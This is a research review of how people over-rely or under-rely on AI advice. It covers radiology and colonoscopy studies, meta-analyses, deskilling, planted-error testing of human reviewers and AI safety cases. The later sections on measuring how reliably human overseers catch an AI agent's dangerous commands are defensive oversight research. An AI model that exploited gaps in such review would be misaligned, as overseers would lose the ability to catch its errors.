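Later reviews tried to establish when each reaction occurs. According to *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), people prefer AI to a human when they think it is more capable and the task doesn't seem to need personal treatment. MIT Sloan reports that a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies supports this and found, for example, that people prefer AI for predicting a product's sales. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed a study that had concluded that patients always prefer a human. They found that patients who knew the AI had the better record preferred the AI.

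These results help predict whether people will consult an AI, but they are less useful for predicting reliance. According to its supplement, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* combined attitudes with behaviour, and people can prefer AI without giving its advice the right weight. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results and found slight aversion on average, with a standardised effect of −0.21. An old average is a weak basis for a forecast because, they argue, aversion varies by context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

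### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Professionals can also fail to benefit from an AI that is better than most of them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026; first version 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Seeing the AI's estimates narrowed the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by about 18%, but the radiologists didn't become more accurate on average.

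Agarwal's team described how the radiologists combined the two sources:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Here "AI evidence" is how many times more likely the AI's estimate is when the patient has the disease than when the patient doesn't. Someone who combined the information correctly would have b and d equal to 1, and would count only the evidence the AI added to her own. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

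Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, and the AI's evidence multiplies the odds of disease by eight. If that evidence is all new to her, her estimate should rise to 67%, but with the weights above it rises to only 34%. If the AI has only detected a shadow she has already considered, her estimate should stay at 20%, but she will still raise it to 34%. The same weights therefore make her rely too little on the AI when its evidence is new and too much when it repeats what she already knows.

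The results fit this pattern. The AI's estimates helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, or when the radiologist was unsure. They made things worse when the AI was uncertain, or when the radiologist was already confident that a disease was absent. On average, these effects roughly cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

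This is consistent with the mammography experiments. They measured harm in cases where the AI was wrong, while Agarwal's team measured how much weight radiologists gave the AI across all cases.

### When a person with AI does worse than the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

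The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with an effect size of 0.54. In one experiment, people were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, and together they reached 69%. In a bird identification task, people were 81% accurate, the AI was 73% accurate, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

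If people decide whether to accept an AI's yes/no answers and end up less accurate than the AI, they must have rejected more right answers than wrong ones. They may still have missed most of its errors. Out of 100 hotel reviews, for example, they could have rejected 10 of the AI's 73 right answers and 6 of its 27 wrong ones. Their accuracy would be 69%, lower than the 73% they would have reached by accepting everything, and their over-reliance (the share of wrong answers they accepted) would be 78%. A score below the AI's therefore doesn't prove that people rarely switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

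The experiments in the meta-analysis were published between 2020 and mid-2023, but newer evidence also shows people both rejecting good AI advice and accepting bad advice. Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament used somewhat newer models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though these are also now well behind the best. In one part of the game, teams gave their own answer and then saw answers from two AIs. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a right AI answer (under-reliance), and their over-reliance rate was 1.7%. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%. Shaw and Nave's participants accepted most of a chatbot's wrong answers to reasoning puzzles.

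Combining people and AI can improve results. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than those of either alone, because the two made different errors.

### Human projection

One theory predicts both kinds of error. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI, which they call human projection. A silly mistake then costs the AI too much trust, and an impressive success earns it too much. In their model, people think of an AI as having a single level of ability, and judge each task's difficulty like this:

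perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for AI

The degree of projection, λ, runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a manager thinks a new AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. She knows that strong human workers fail an easy task 1% of the time and weak ones 20%. On a hard task, the rates are 50% and 90%. If she judges the AI by these rates, seeing it fail the easy task lowers her estimate that it is strong from 50% to 5%, while seeing it fail the hard task lowers it only to 36%. Success on the hard task raises her estimate to 83%, and success on the easy one only to 55%. These would be sensible conclusions about a person. But if how hard a task is for people has nothing to do with whether the AI fails it, failing an easy task is no worse a sign than failing a hard one.

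Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 school maths questions to test whether people expect AI to struggle with the same questions that people do. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of them right, and people got 67%. A question's difficulty for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT would get it right. Even so, the 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results expected it to do worse on questions that people found hard. They also lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy question than after it failed a hard one, and gained more after it solved a hard question than after it solved an easy one.

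In a second experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose between a human and an AI, and saw whether their choice succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to use the AI only for the hard tasks. After 60 rounds, 34% of the participants whose AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot still chose it for everything, compared with 15% of those whose AI was presented as a neutral "black box". With the humanlike AI, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% with the black box. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

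Projection can also make people give up on a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The mistakes were equally useless, but some were more reasonable by human standards. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food. Trust fell 75% more after the unreasonable mistakes. Of the parents who saw those mistakes, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot and 1.3% used it, compared with 49% and 3.3% of the others. The evidence on use is much weaker because only about 6 and 15 people used the chatbot.

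The theory matters most for AI systems whose strengths differ from people's. If a model rarely makes silly mistakes, projection is more likely to cause over-reliance, because people who see it solve a hard problem may trust it with an easy task it does badly.

### Conditions that decide the direction

People usually switch to an AI's answer less often after seeing it make errors, as in Dietvorst's studies and the experiment with Dewey. But users have no such reason to doubt an AI whose mistakes come to light months later, or never. Seeing errors doesn't always reduce reliance, either. Logg and colleagues cite an experiment in which people still preferred a computer's arguments after seeing it make mistakes.

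People also switch less when they are confident in their own judgment. When Logg's team repeated the airline task, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another person, but only 66% chose it over themselves. National security professionals gave advice so little weight that, with an algorithm's advice, they forecast less accurately than members of the public. Discounting advice can also protect experts when the advice is bad, as it may have done for the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. However, Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted which radiologists benefited from it.

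Fear of blame could lead people to reject AI advice or to follow it. Research cited by Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) found that people prefer doctors who don't consult algorithms for medical decisions, which gives doctors a reason to avoid algorithms. But a judge can cite a low risk score to defend a lenient decision. Agarwal's team considered whether concern about liability made radiologists accept the AI's estimates only when those estimates raised the probability of disease, but the data didn't fit this explanation. Radiologists also lowered their own estimates when the AI was confident that a disease was absent. The X-rays came from past cases, so the experiment can't show how radiologists behave when they could be sued.

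When checking takes a lot of effort, people tend to do whatever the software makes easiest, as with drug alerts and permission prompts. For example, accepting a diagnostic model's advice is easier if the model fills in the report automatically, while ignoring it is easier if people must write a reason for changing their own answer.

People may reject an AI's advice but accept its decisions by default when it acts on its own, because they may never notice that they would have done something else. Gor's trivia players used slightly too little of the AIs' advice, but usually waited too long to mute an AI that was answering for them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly.

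### Giving each direction a probability

Suppose a hospital plans to give its clinicians a model that judges whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Clinicians will record their own answer before seeing the model's. The numbers below are invented, except those from the experiments above.

1. **Estimate how often the AI will be right when it disagrees with a clinician.** For yes/no answers, q = ½ + (AI accuracy − clinician accuracy) / (2 × disagreement rate). If the model is 85% accurate, the clinicians are 75% accurate and they disagree on 25% of cases, q is 70%. A reasonable 80% range might be 60% to 80%, since the model may do worse at a new hospital.

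2. **Estimate how often clinicians will switch.** Agarwal's radiologists closed about 18% of the gap between their estimates and the AI's, while Gor's players adopted between 28% and 86% of answers. Neither figure measures exactly the same thing as s, so the range should be wide.

3. **Adjust for the conditions.** These clinicians are experienced, commit to an answer first and have to do extra work to change it, all of which reduce switching. An 80% range of 15% to 65% seems reasonable.

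4. **Compare the two ranges.** The midpoints are 70% and 40%. If the two quantities are independent and roughly normally distributed, there is about a 92% chance that q is larger than s, which would mean that clinicians rely on the model too little. The specialists in Logg's study got the direction wrong, so a careful forecaster might lower this to 85%, leaving 15% for too much reliance.

5. **Repeat the estimate for other conditions.** If the model's answer appears first and clinicians are in a hurry, s might be between 45% and 95%. The midpoints are then equal, and the two directions are equally likely.

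The forecaster should also make separate estimates for patient groups on whom the model performs worse. Suppose the model is right in only 20% to 40% of disagreements about children, and clinicians switch to its answer as often as they do for adults. The same calculation then gives about a 68% chance that clinicians rely on the model too much for children. If children are a small share of patients, the hospital's overall figures could still show too little reliance.

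## How reliance changes after deployment and how to measure it

A hospital that measures how often its clinicians rely on an AI model in the first month can't assume the rate will be the same a year later. The clinicians get used to the model, the vendor changes it, and new staff copy their colleagues. A forecast of reliance therefore needs to estimate how the rate will change after launch and include a plan for measuring it again.

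### Why a rate measured at launch goes out of date

People respond less to a warning or request they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation. Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. Habituation could also build up over months, but a decline within one session doesn't prove that it does.

Trust can grow too. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people who talked with an AI over a month. The share of conversation in which they agreed with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, while the share showing independent thinking stayed at about 7%. This is only weak evidence of over-reliance, because the AI may have been right and participants also questioned it slightly more by the end. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants rated AI as more reliable over three survey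 waves but became more wary about the safety of their data. Neither rating measures whether participants accepted what the AI told them.

An upgrade can lower the detection rate even if reviewers work exactly as before. The online workers who checked greenhouse gas figures caught 82% of digit slips but only 31% of errors about reporting rules. If a model makes equal numbers of each, similar reviewers will catch about 57% of its errors. If an upgrade then removes nine tenths of the slips and none of the rule errors, they will catch about 36%. Fewer errors will get through (35 instead of 44 in work that used to contain 100), but anyone who still assumes a detection rate of 57% will greatly overestimate the share of errors that reviewers catch.

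### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also get worse at the task itself if the AI does most of it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after.

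The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All were experienced, having each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study doesn't establish that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients and the pace of work may both have changed. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, which would also happen if the earlier rates had been high by chance. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that it isn't clear whether all the later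 patients were randomly assigned to examinations without AI.

The results with the software on are also puzzling. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier, although randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection. Either something other than unaided skill had changed, or the doctors had become less careful on all days, or the difference was due to chance. A centre that began measuring only after the launch would have found a detection rate 2.9 percentage points higher with AI than without it, and wouldn't have known that both rates were lower than before the launch.

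Later studies haven't found the same fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
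|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and they may have improved with practice anyway.

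The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured them, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. A hospital whose AI software is sometimes unavailable is more like the Polish centres.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), a Japanese study of 4,712 matched examinations over three years at one centre, found no decline on examinations without AI. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the software. Over three years, ordinary improvement could also hide some loss of skill.

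Short experiments on other tasks have found that people perform worse once the AI is gone. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved their results at first, but after losing it they did worse than people who had never had it and were more likely to give up. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that making AI help cheaper led people to ask for it more often on logic puzzles, and that those who asked did worse afterwards. The link between asking for help and doing worse is a correlation, and people who struggle with puzzles probably ask for more help. Neither paper shows whether professionals with decades of experience would be affected in the same way.

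None of these studies measured how often people catch an AI's errors, which is what a forecaster usually needs to know. A cautious forecaster could multiply the odds of detection by a number between 0.7 and 1 for the first few months of routine use. The lower figure is close to the Polish result and the upper figure is close to the Norwegian one. A reviewer who catches half of the errors at launch would then catch between 41% and 50%.

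### When people refuse to work without AI

Measuring how AI affects people usually requires a comparison group without AI, and such groups are getting harder to recruit. After its trial with 16 developers, METR started a second one in August 2025 that used the same basic design with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part. They didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour.

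Between 30% and 50% of those who did join told METR that they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some participants didn't finish tasks on which they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

A trial makes AI look less useful than it is if developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on 60 of them and 40% on the other 40, an average saving of 19%. If she holds back 30 of those 40 tasks, the measured saving will be 10%. Leaving out the developers who are keenest on AI has the same effect.

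METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers who had been in the first trial and by 4% for new ones, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, but says its data are very weak evidence of its size. Refusals may also reflect lower pay as well as dependence on AI, because METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour.

Tests of reliance can go wrong in the same way. If a company asks for volunteers to work without AI for a day, the people who depend on it most will tend to stay away, and the company will underestimate how much skill its staff have lost. It would do better to assign people to the test, keep the test short and report how many tried to avoid it. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and a return to fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either always or never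 with AI. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but even more of them would probably decline to take part.

### A model of how habits spread

A new employee who sees everyone around her approve requests without reading them may start doing the same. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates this process. A complex adaptive system is a group whose members keep adjusting to each other, so its behavior can be hard to predict from studying one member.

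The simulation has 400 artificial users who each face 100 tasks in turn. For each task, a user works alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or checks it. Users start with a belief about how good the AI is and update it as they go. They learn whether the AI was right only when they check, and answers they accept unchecked leave them with too favourable an impression. The most important assumption is about colleagues:

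appeal of accepting unchecked = trust in the AI − effort + s × share of colleagues who accept unchecked

The number s is the strength of social proof, the tendency to do what we see others do. In the model, if s is 0.3 and half of a user's colleagues accept the AI's output without checking it, her odds of accepting rather than checking rise by a factor of about 4.5.

With a poor AI and hard tasks, users check 29% of the time when s is 0 and 0.2% of the time when s is 0.6. Learning from colleagues' experience with the AI makes users' opinions more alike, but it doesn't raise the group's average trust or cause this drop by itself. Biswas expects checking to decline gradually in practice, which would make the change hard to notice.

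The collapse isn't surprising, given the model's assumption that seeing others accept makes accepting more attractive. Nobody has measured s in a real workplace, and the model keeps both the AI's quality and the network of colleagues fixed. Biswas presents the results as hypotheses to test, not forecasts, so the 0.2% figure isn't suitable for use in estimates.

Biswas also used the model to compare remedies when users check only 4% of the time. Making checking easier raises this to 12%, weakening social proof raises it to 17%, and letting users see colleagues check raises it to 100%. But Biswas gave the visibility of checking a strength of 1.0, more than three times that of the social proof it had to overcome, and weaker settings produced only partial recovery. The ranking may therefore depend more on these settings than on how workplaces operate. A company could test the effect of visibility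 cheaply by showing some teams how often their colleagues open the details of a request, then comparing their detection rates with those of other teams.

### What interventions do

Companies often add explanations to an AI's output, hoping they will help people notice bad output. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. People who got explanations with the AI's answers did 0.09 standard deviations better than people who got only the answers, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and could easily have been zero. Haag measured accuracy, so the result doesn't show directly whether people accepted fewer wrong answers. Partial explanations, which leave something for the user to work out, may help more. *Cognitive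 Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that they reduced over-reliance in two experiments with 474 people in total.

Another approach is cognitive forcing, or designing software so that people have to think before they accept an answer. They might have to give their own answer first, or wait for the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several such designs on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient that added the most carbohydrate. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time.

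| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter, a standardised effect of 0.36. But when the AI was wrong, people given cognitive forcing still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also did worse when the AI was right. Judging from the averages, they answered about 67% of the questions correctly in those cases, compared with 72% for the group that only got explanations. They also found the system more complex. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that reduce over-reliance most are often the ones people find most frustrating.

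Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found a similar tradeoff in three experiments on judging whether two photographs showed the same person. In one, participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy didn't improve. In another, participants could choose when to see the AI's answer, and they followed it more often when they had asked for it, so giving advice only on request doesn't always reduce reliance.

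Simple arithmetic shows why accuracy is so hard to raise when the AI is good:

change in accuracy = p × rise in detection rate − (1 − p) × rise in under-reliance

Here p is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, which was 7.5% in the face-matching experiments. At that error rate, a new procedure that raises the detection rate by 10 percentage points adds 0.75 points to accuracy. That gain disappears if people also reject about 0.8 percentage points more of the right answers. The procedure may still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does far more damage than rejecting a right one.

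Less is known about how much training helps. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians make their own assessment first and practise on simulated cases where the AI is deliberately wrong. This is sensible, but it isn't a measured result. The puzzle solvers who got pay and instant feedback rejected about twice as many wrong answers, which suggests that practice with feedback can help, at least while the feedback continues. Using an AI doesn't seem to teach people to manage without it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, people did better during sessions with the AI, but their own reasoning didn't improve over the month.

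Holding people accountable for overall accuracy reduced automation bias in flight simulators, where experimenters could score every decision. In an office, a manager may discover a missed error only when it causes damage, and blaming people then may teach them to reject more AI output, whether or not it is correct. Accountability is more likely to work if managers can measure both missed errors and wrongly rejected output.

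It isn't clear that any of these gains last. The meal experiment took participants about 15 minutes, and Haag's analysis didn't cover longer-term learning. People may learn to click through a forced pause just as they click through permission prompts. A forecaster shouldn't count on a reduction in over-reliance beyond the first few weeks unless a later test confirms it.

### Planting errors in normal work

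The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to plant known errors in the AI's output during ordinary work, without telling reviewers which ones are planted. The organisation first lists the kinds of error that matter and decides what counts as catching one. For a coding agent, it might count an error as caught only if the reviewer rejects the command, not if they approve it and complain afterwards. Each kind of error needs its own detection rate, because reviewers can catch most obvious errors and still miss most subtle ones.

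The planted errors should look like errors the system makes. Software should place them at random times, or the tests may all happen in the morning, when reviewers are fresh. The organisation should also record how often reviewers reject correct output, since a team that rejects everything will catch every planted error.

A miss rate alone doesn't show whether the AI caused the misses. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to estimate this by comparing people who saw an AI's advice with people who judged the same cases alone. If 60% of people working alone get a case right, but only 45% do after seeing the AI's wrong answer, about a quarter of those who would have been right appear to have followed the AI. That group would probably benefit from cognitive forcing, while the 40% who would have been wrong anyway need more training in the task.

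### How many errors to plant

Suppose a company wants evidence that its reviewers catch at least 90% of a certain kind of error. If they catch only 90%, the chance that they catch all of n independent planted errors is 0.9ⁿ. For 28 errors this is 5.2%, and for 29 it is 4.7%. So catching all of 29 is the least that supports a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. A company that allows some misses has to plant more:

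| Errors missed | Planted errors needed for 90% | Planted errors needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

The company has to choose a row before it starts. If it plants 29, sees one miss and then continues to 46, it gets a second chance to pass, and the 95% no longer holds.

A test with 29 errors is also easy to fail. Reviewers who catch 95% of errors on average have only a 23% chance of catching all 29. A failed test therefore doesn't show that their catch rate is below 90%, and a company that expects its reviewers to be only slightly better than the target should plan a much larger test.

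The errors must also be independent, which they aren't if one careless person reviews most of them. A common correction is:

effective number = total planted / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of errors each reviewer sees, and r is how similar one reviewer's results are to each other, from 0 to 1. If ten reviewers see ten errors each and r is 0.2, the 100 errors provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. It's therefore better to use more reviewers and show each of them fewer errors.

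Detecting a change requires more planted errors than passing a single test. A company needs about 200 independent errors in each round to have an 80% chance of noticing that the detection rate has fallen from 90% to 80%. If twenty engineers each approve 100 commands a day and one command in 1,000 is planted, the company will have 29 results in three weeks and 200 in about five months.

### When to repeat the test

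The first round of measurement should happen before or soon after launch, because the Polish study shows that a later baseline can be misleading. Each round should cover both the start and the end of long sessions, with separate results for each. A new round should follow every change in what reviewers see or have to click, and every model upgrade, because the new model's errors may be harder to spot.

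Between rounds, a company can keep planting a few errors and track the results with a running total. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* used this kind of running total, called cumulative summation, to follow doctors' detection over time. In a simple version, if a team should catch 90% of errors, each catch adds 0.1 to the total and each miss subtracts 0.9. The total fluctuates around zero while the team's catch rate stays at 90%, and trends downward if the rate drops. At a true rate of 80%, the total falls by about 10 for every 100 planted errors.

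Companies can also test people without the AI. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose regular "AI-off" assessments to calculate how fast unaided performance is changing:

drift = (later score − earlier score) / time between them

They have tried this only in a simulation. The tests need tasks of equal difficulty, or an easier second test will hide a loss of skill. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* argues for regular work without AI for a different reason, which is that people need practice to stay good enough to oversee it, just as pilots have to fly without autopilot. The same sessions could provide both practice and measurement.

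### Scoring the forecast and deciding when to revise it

A forecaster should write down a range for each round before anyone sees the results, along with the population, the kinds of error and the model version. One standard way to score an 80% range is:

score = width of the range + 10 × distance from the range to the result

The distance is zero if the result is inside the range, and lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to 25% for the engineers' detection rate, another gives 2% to 10%, and the result is 14%. The first scores 24, the width of the range. The second scores 48, which is 8 for width plus 40 for missing by 4 points. If the result had been 9%, the second would have scored 8 and beaten the first. Always answering "0% to 100%" scores badly because width adds to the score, but narrow ranges help only if they contain the result often enough. A single score depends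 mostly on luck, and a test with few planted errors adds noise, so scores are more informative when averaged over many forecasts.

The company should also decide in advance what result would lead it to revise the forecast. Suppose it expects reviewers to detect 90% of errors and plants 60 independent errors each quarter. It could commit to a revision if reviewers miss 11 or more. If the detection rate is still 90%, reviewers will miss that many by chance in about 3% of quarters. If the rate has dropped to 75%, the company has about a 91% chance of noticing in the first quarter after the drop. Without such a rule, managers can explain any bad quarter as bad luck. After some events, such as the release of a new model or a change to a default, the company should revise the forecast without waiting for a test.

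### Risks of planting errors

A planted error must not be able to do harm if someone accepts it. Software can stop a planted command from running, but a fake drug recommendation could reach a patient. A hospital should therefore plant errors in simulated or past cases unless it can guarantee to intercept every one before treatment. Somebody outside the review team should keep a list of the planted items, and software should remove any that get past the reviewers. Planted items also take up attention, and a reviewer busy with a fake emergency may miss a real one.

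Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when. Secret testing would give more natural results, but staff who found out could reasonably feel deceived, and some might start treating every strange output as a test, so a real attack or fault would get too little attention. Reporting results by team is also safer than punishing individuals, because people who fear for their jobs will reject good output or warn each other about the tests.

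The tests also change the catch rate they measure. If one real command in 10,000 is dangerous and the company adds a planted one per 1,000, reviewers will see dangerous commands about eleven times as often as they otherwise would. They will probably catch a larger share, since people tend to miss more when errors are rare. That may be a good reason to keep testing permanently, but a company that stops can't assume reviewers will keep catching the same share.

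## Using a reliance forecast in a safety case

Once an organisation knows roughly what share of an AI system's errors its staff catch, it has to decide whether that share is high enough to justify running the system. In nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries, companies set out their reasons for such a decision in a safety case.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a company wants a coding agent to work on its live systems, with an engineer approving each command. A very short safety case might have these parts:

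- The claim is that dangerous commands will run on the live systems no more than five times a year.
- The argument is that the agent will propose about 20 dangerous commands a year, that an engineer will see each one before it runs, and that engineers will reject 90% of them, which leaves about two.
- The evidence is a log of how many commands the agent runs, a test of how many are dangerous, and a planted-error test of the engineers.

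According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after a fire at the Windscale reactor. The offshore oil and rail industries followed after fatal accidents. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues proposed using safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) described what one would contain. The developer writes the case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

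Buhl's team also lists scope as part of a safety case, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. These include assumptions about how people will use the system and how well its safeguards work. In the paper's sample case, anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant watches for misuse and flags it to a staff member. The case rests mainly on the model being unable to cause a catastrophe, so it wouldn't matter much if the staff member ignored the flags. For much more capable systems, Buhl and colleagues expect developers to argue that their safeguards work or that the system won't use its abilities to do harm. An argument from safeguards will often depend on people, such as the staff who receive the flags.

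AI companies are still working out what safety evidence they'll require. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that structured safety documents should be mandatory before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Each review covers the safeguards as well as the model, and if the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or hold back the release.

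Specialists in older kinds of safety case think AI researchers have adopted the term but left out much of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most AI safety cases justify a release after the developer has finished building the system. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and that tests only confirm this. They also criticise a published template that uses evidence to directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is enough. Developers can easily make the same mistake about human oversight. A log showing that an engineer approved every command is evidence only that someone clicked, so a safety case also needs an argument that includes how often engineers catch unsafe commands.

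Habli and colleagues point out that safety cases for frontier AI usually examine a model's capabilities apart from any particular workplace. At that stage nobody knows who will oversee the model, so nobody can have measured what share of its errors they catch. The developer writing the case has to forecast that share or limit the case to workplaces where the customer has measured it.

It also isn't clear how much safety cases help. Habli's team says there is no robust evidence that they work as a form of regulation, and notes that the official review of a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 warned of safety cases turning into paperwork. Buhl and colleagues cite research in which most practitioners considered them effective, but those practitioners may have an interest in thinking so. The best, though modest, reason to write one here is that it makes a company put a number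 on what it expects its reviewers to do, which somebody can then check.

### Where people enter the argument

"A qualified engineer reviews every command" sounds like one safeguard, but several things have to go right:

P(stopped) = P(reviewed) × P(noticed | reviewed) × P(rejected | noticed) × P(in time | rejected)

If each of these happens 95% of the time, engineers stop only 81% of dangerous commands. To stop 90%, each would have to happen more than 97% of the time. A company can also assume that people will use the system only as intended. That assumption isn't in the formula, because unintended use changes how many dangerous actions there are to stop.

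| Assumption | How it can fail | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews the action | A standing rule approves it, or she clicks without reading | Settings data, and screen recordings from a sample of sessions |
| She notices the danger | The command runs a script she hasn't seen | Planted errors of the same kind |
| She has the authority to reject it | Her manager wants the work finished today | Records of rejections that delayed something important |
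| She has time to act | The damage is done before she looks | Timed drills |
| People use the system as intended | Staff connect it to data or systems the case doesn't cover | Access logs, and surveys that protect people who admit it |

A planted-error test in which people must reject a command before it runs measures the first two assumptions together and part of the third. It can't show whether an engineer would still reject a command her manager asked for. Habli and colleagues mention workplaces where people don't feel safe disagreeing with an AI's decision, which hinders oversight even if they notice the problem.

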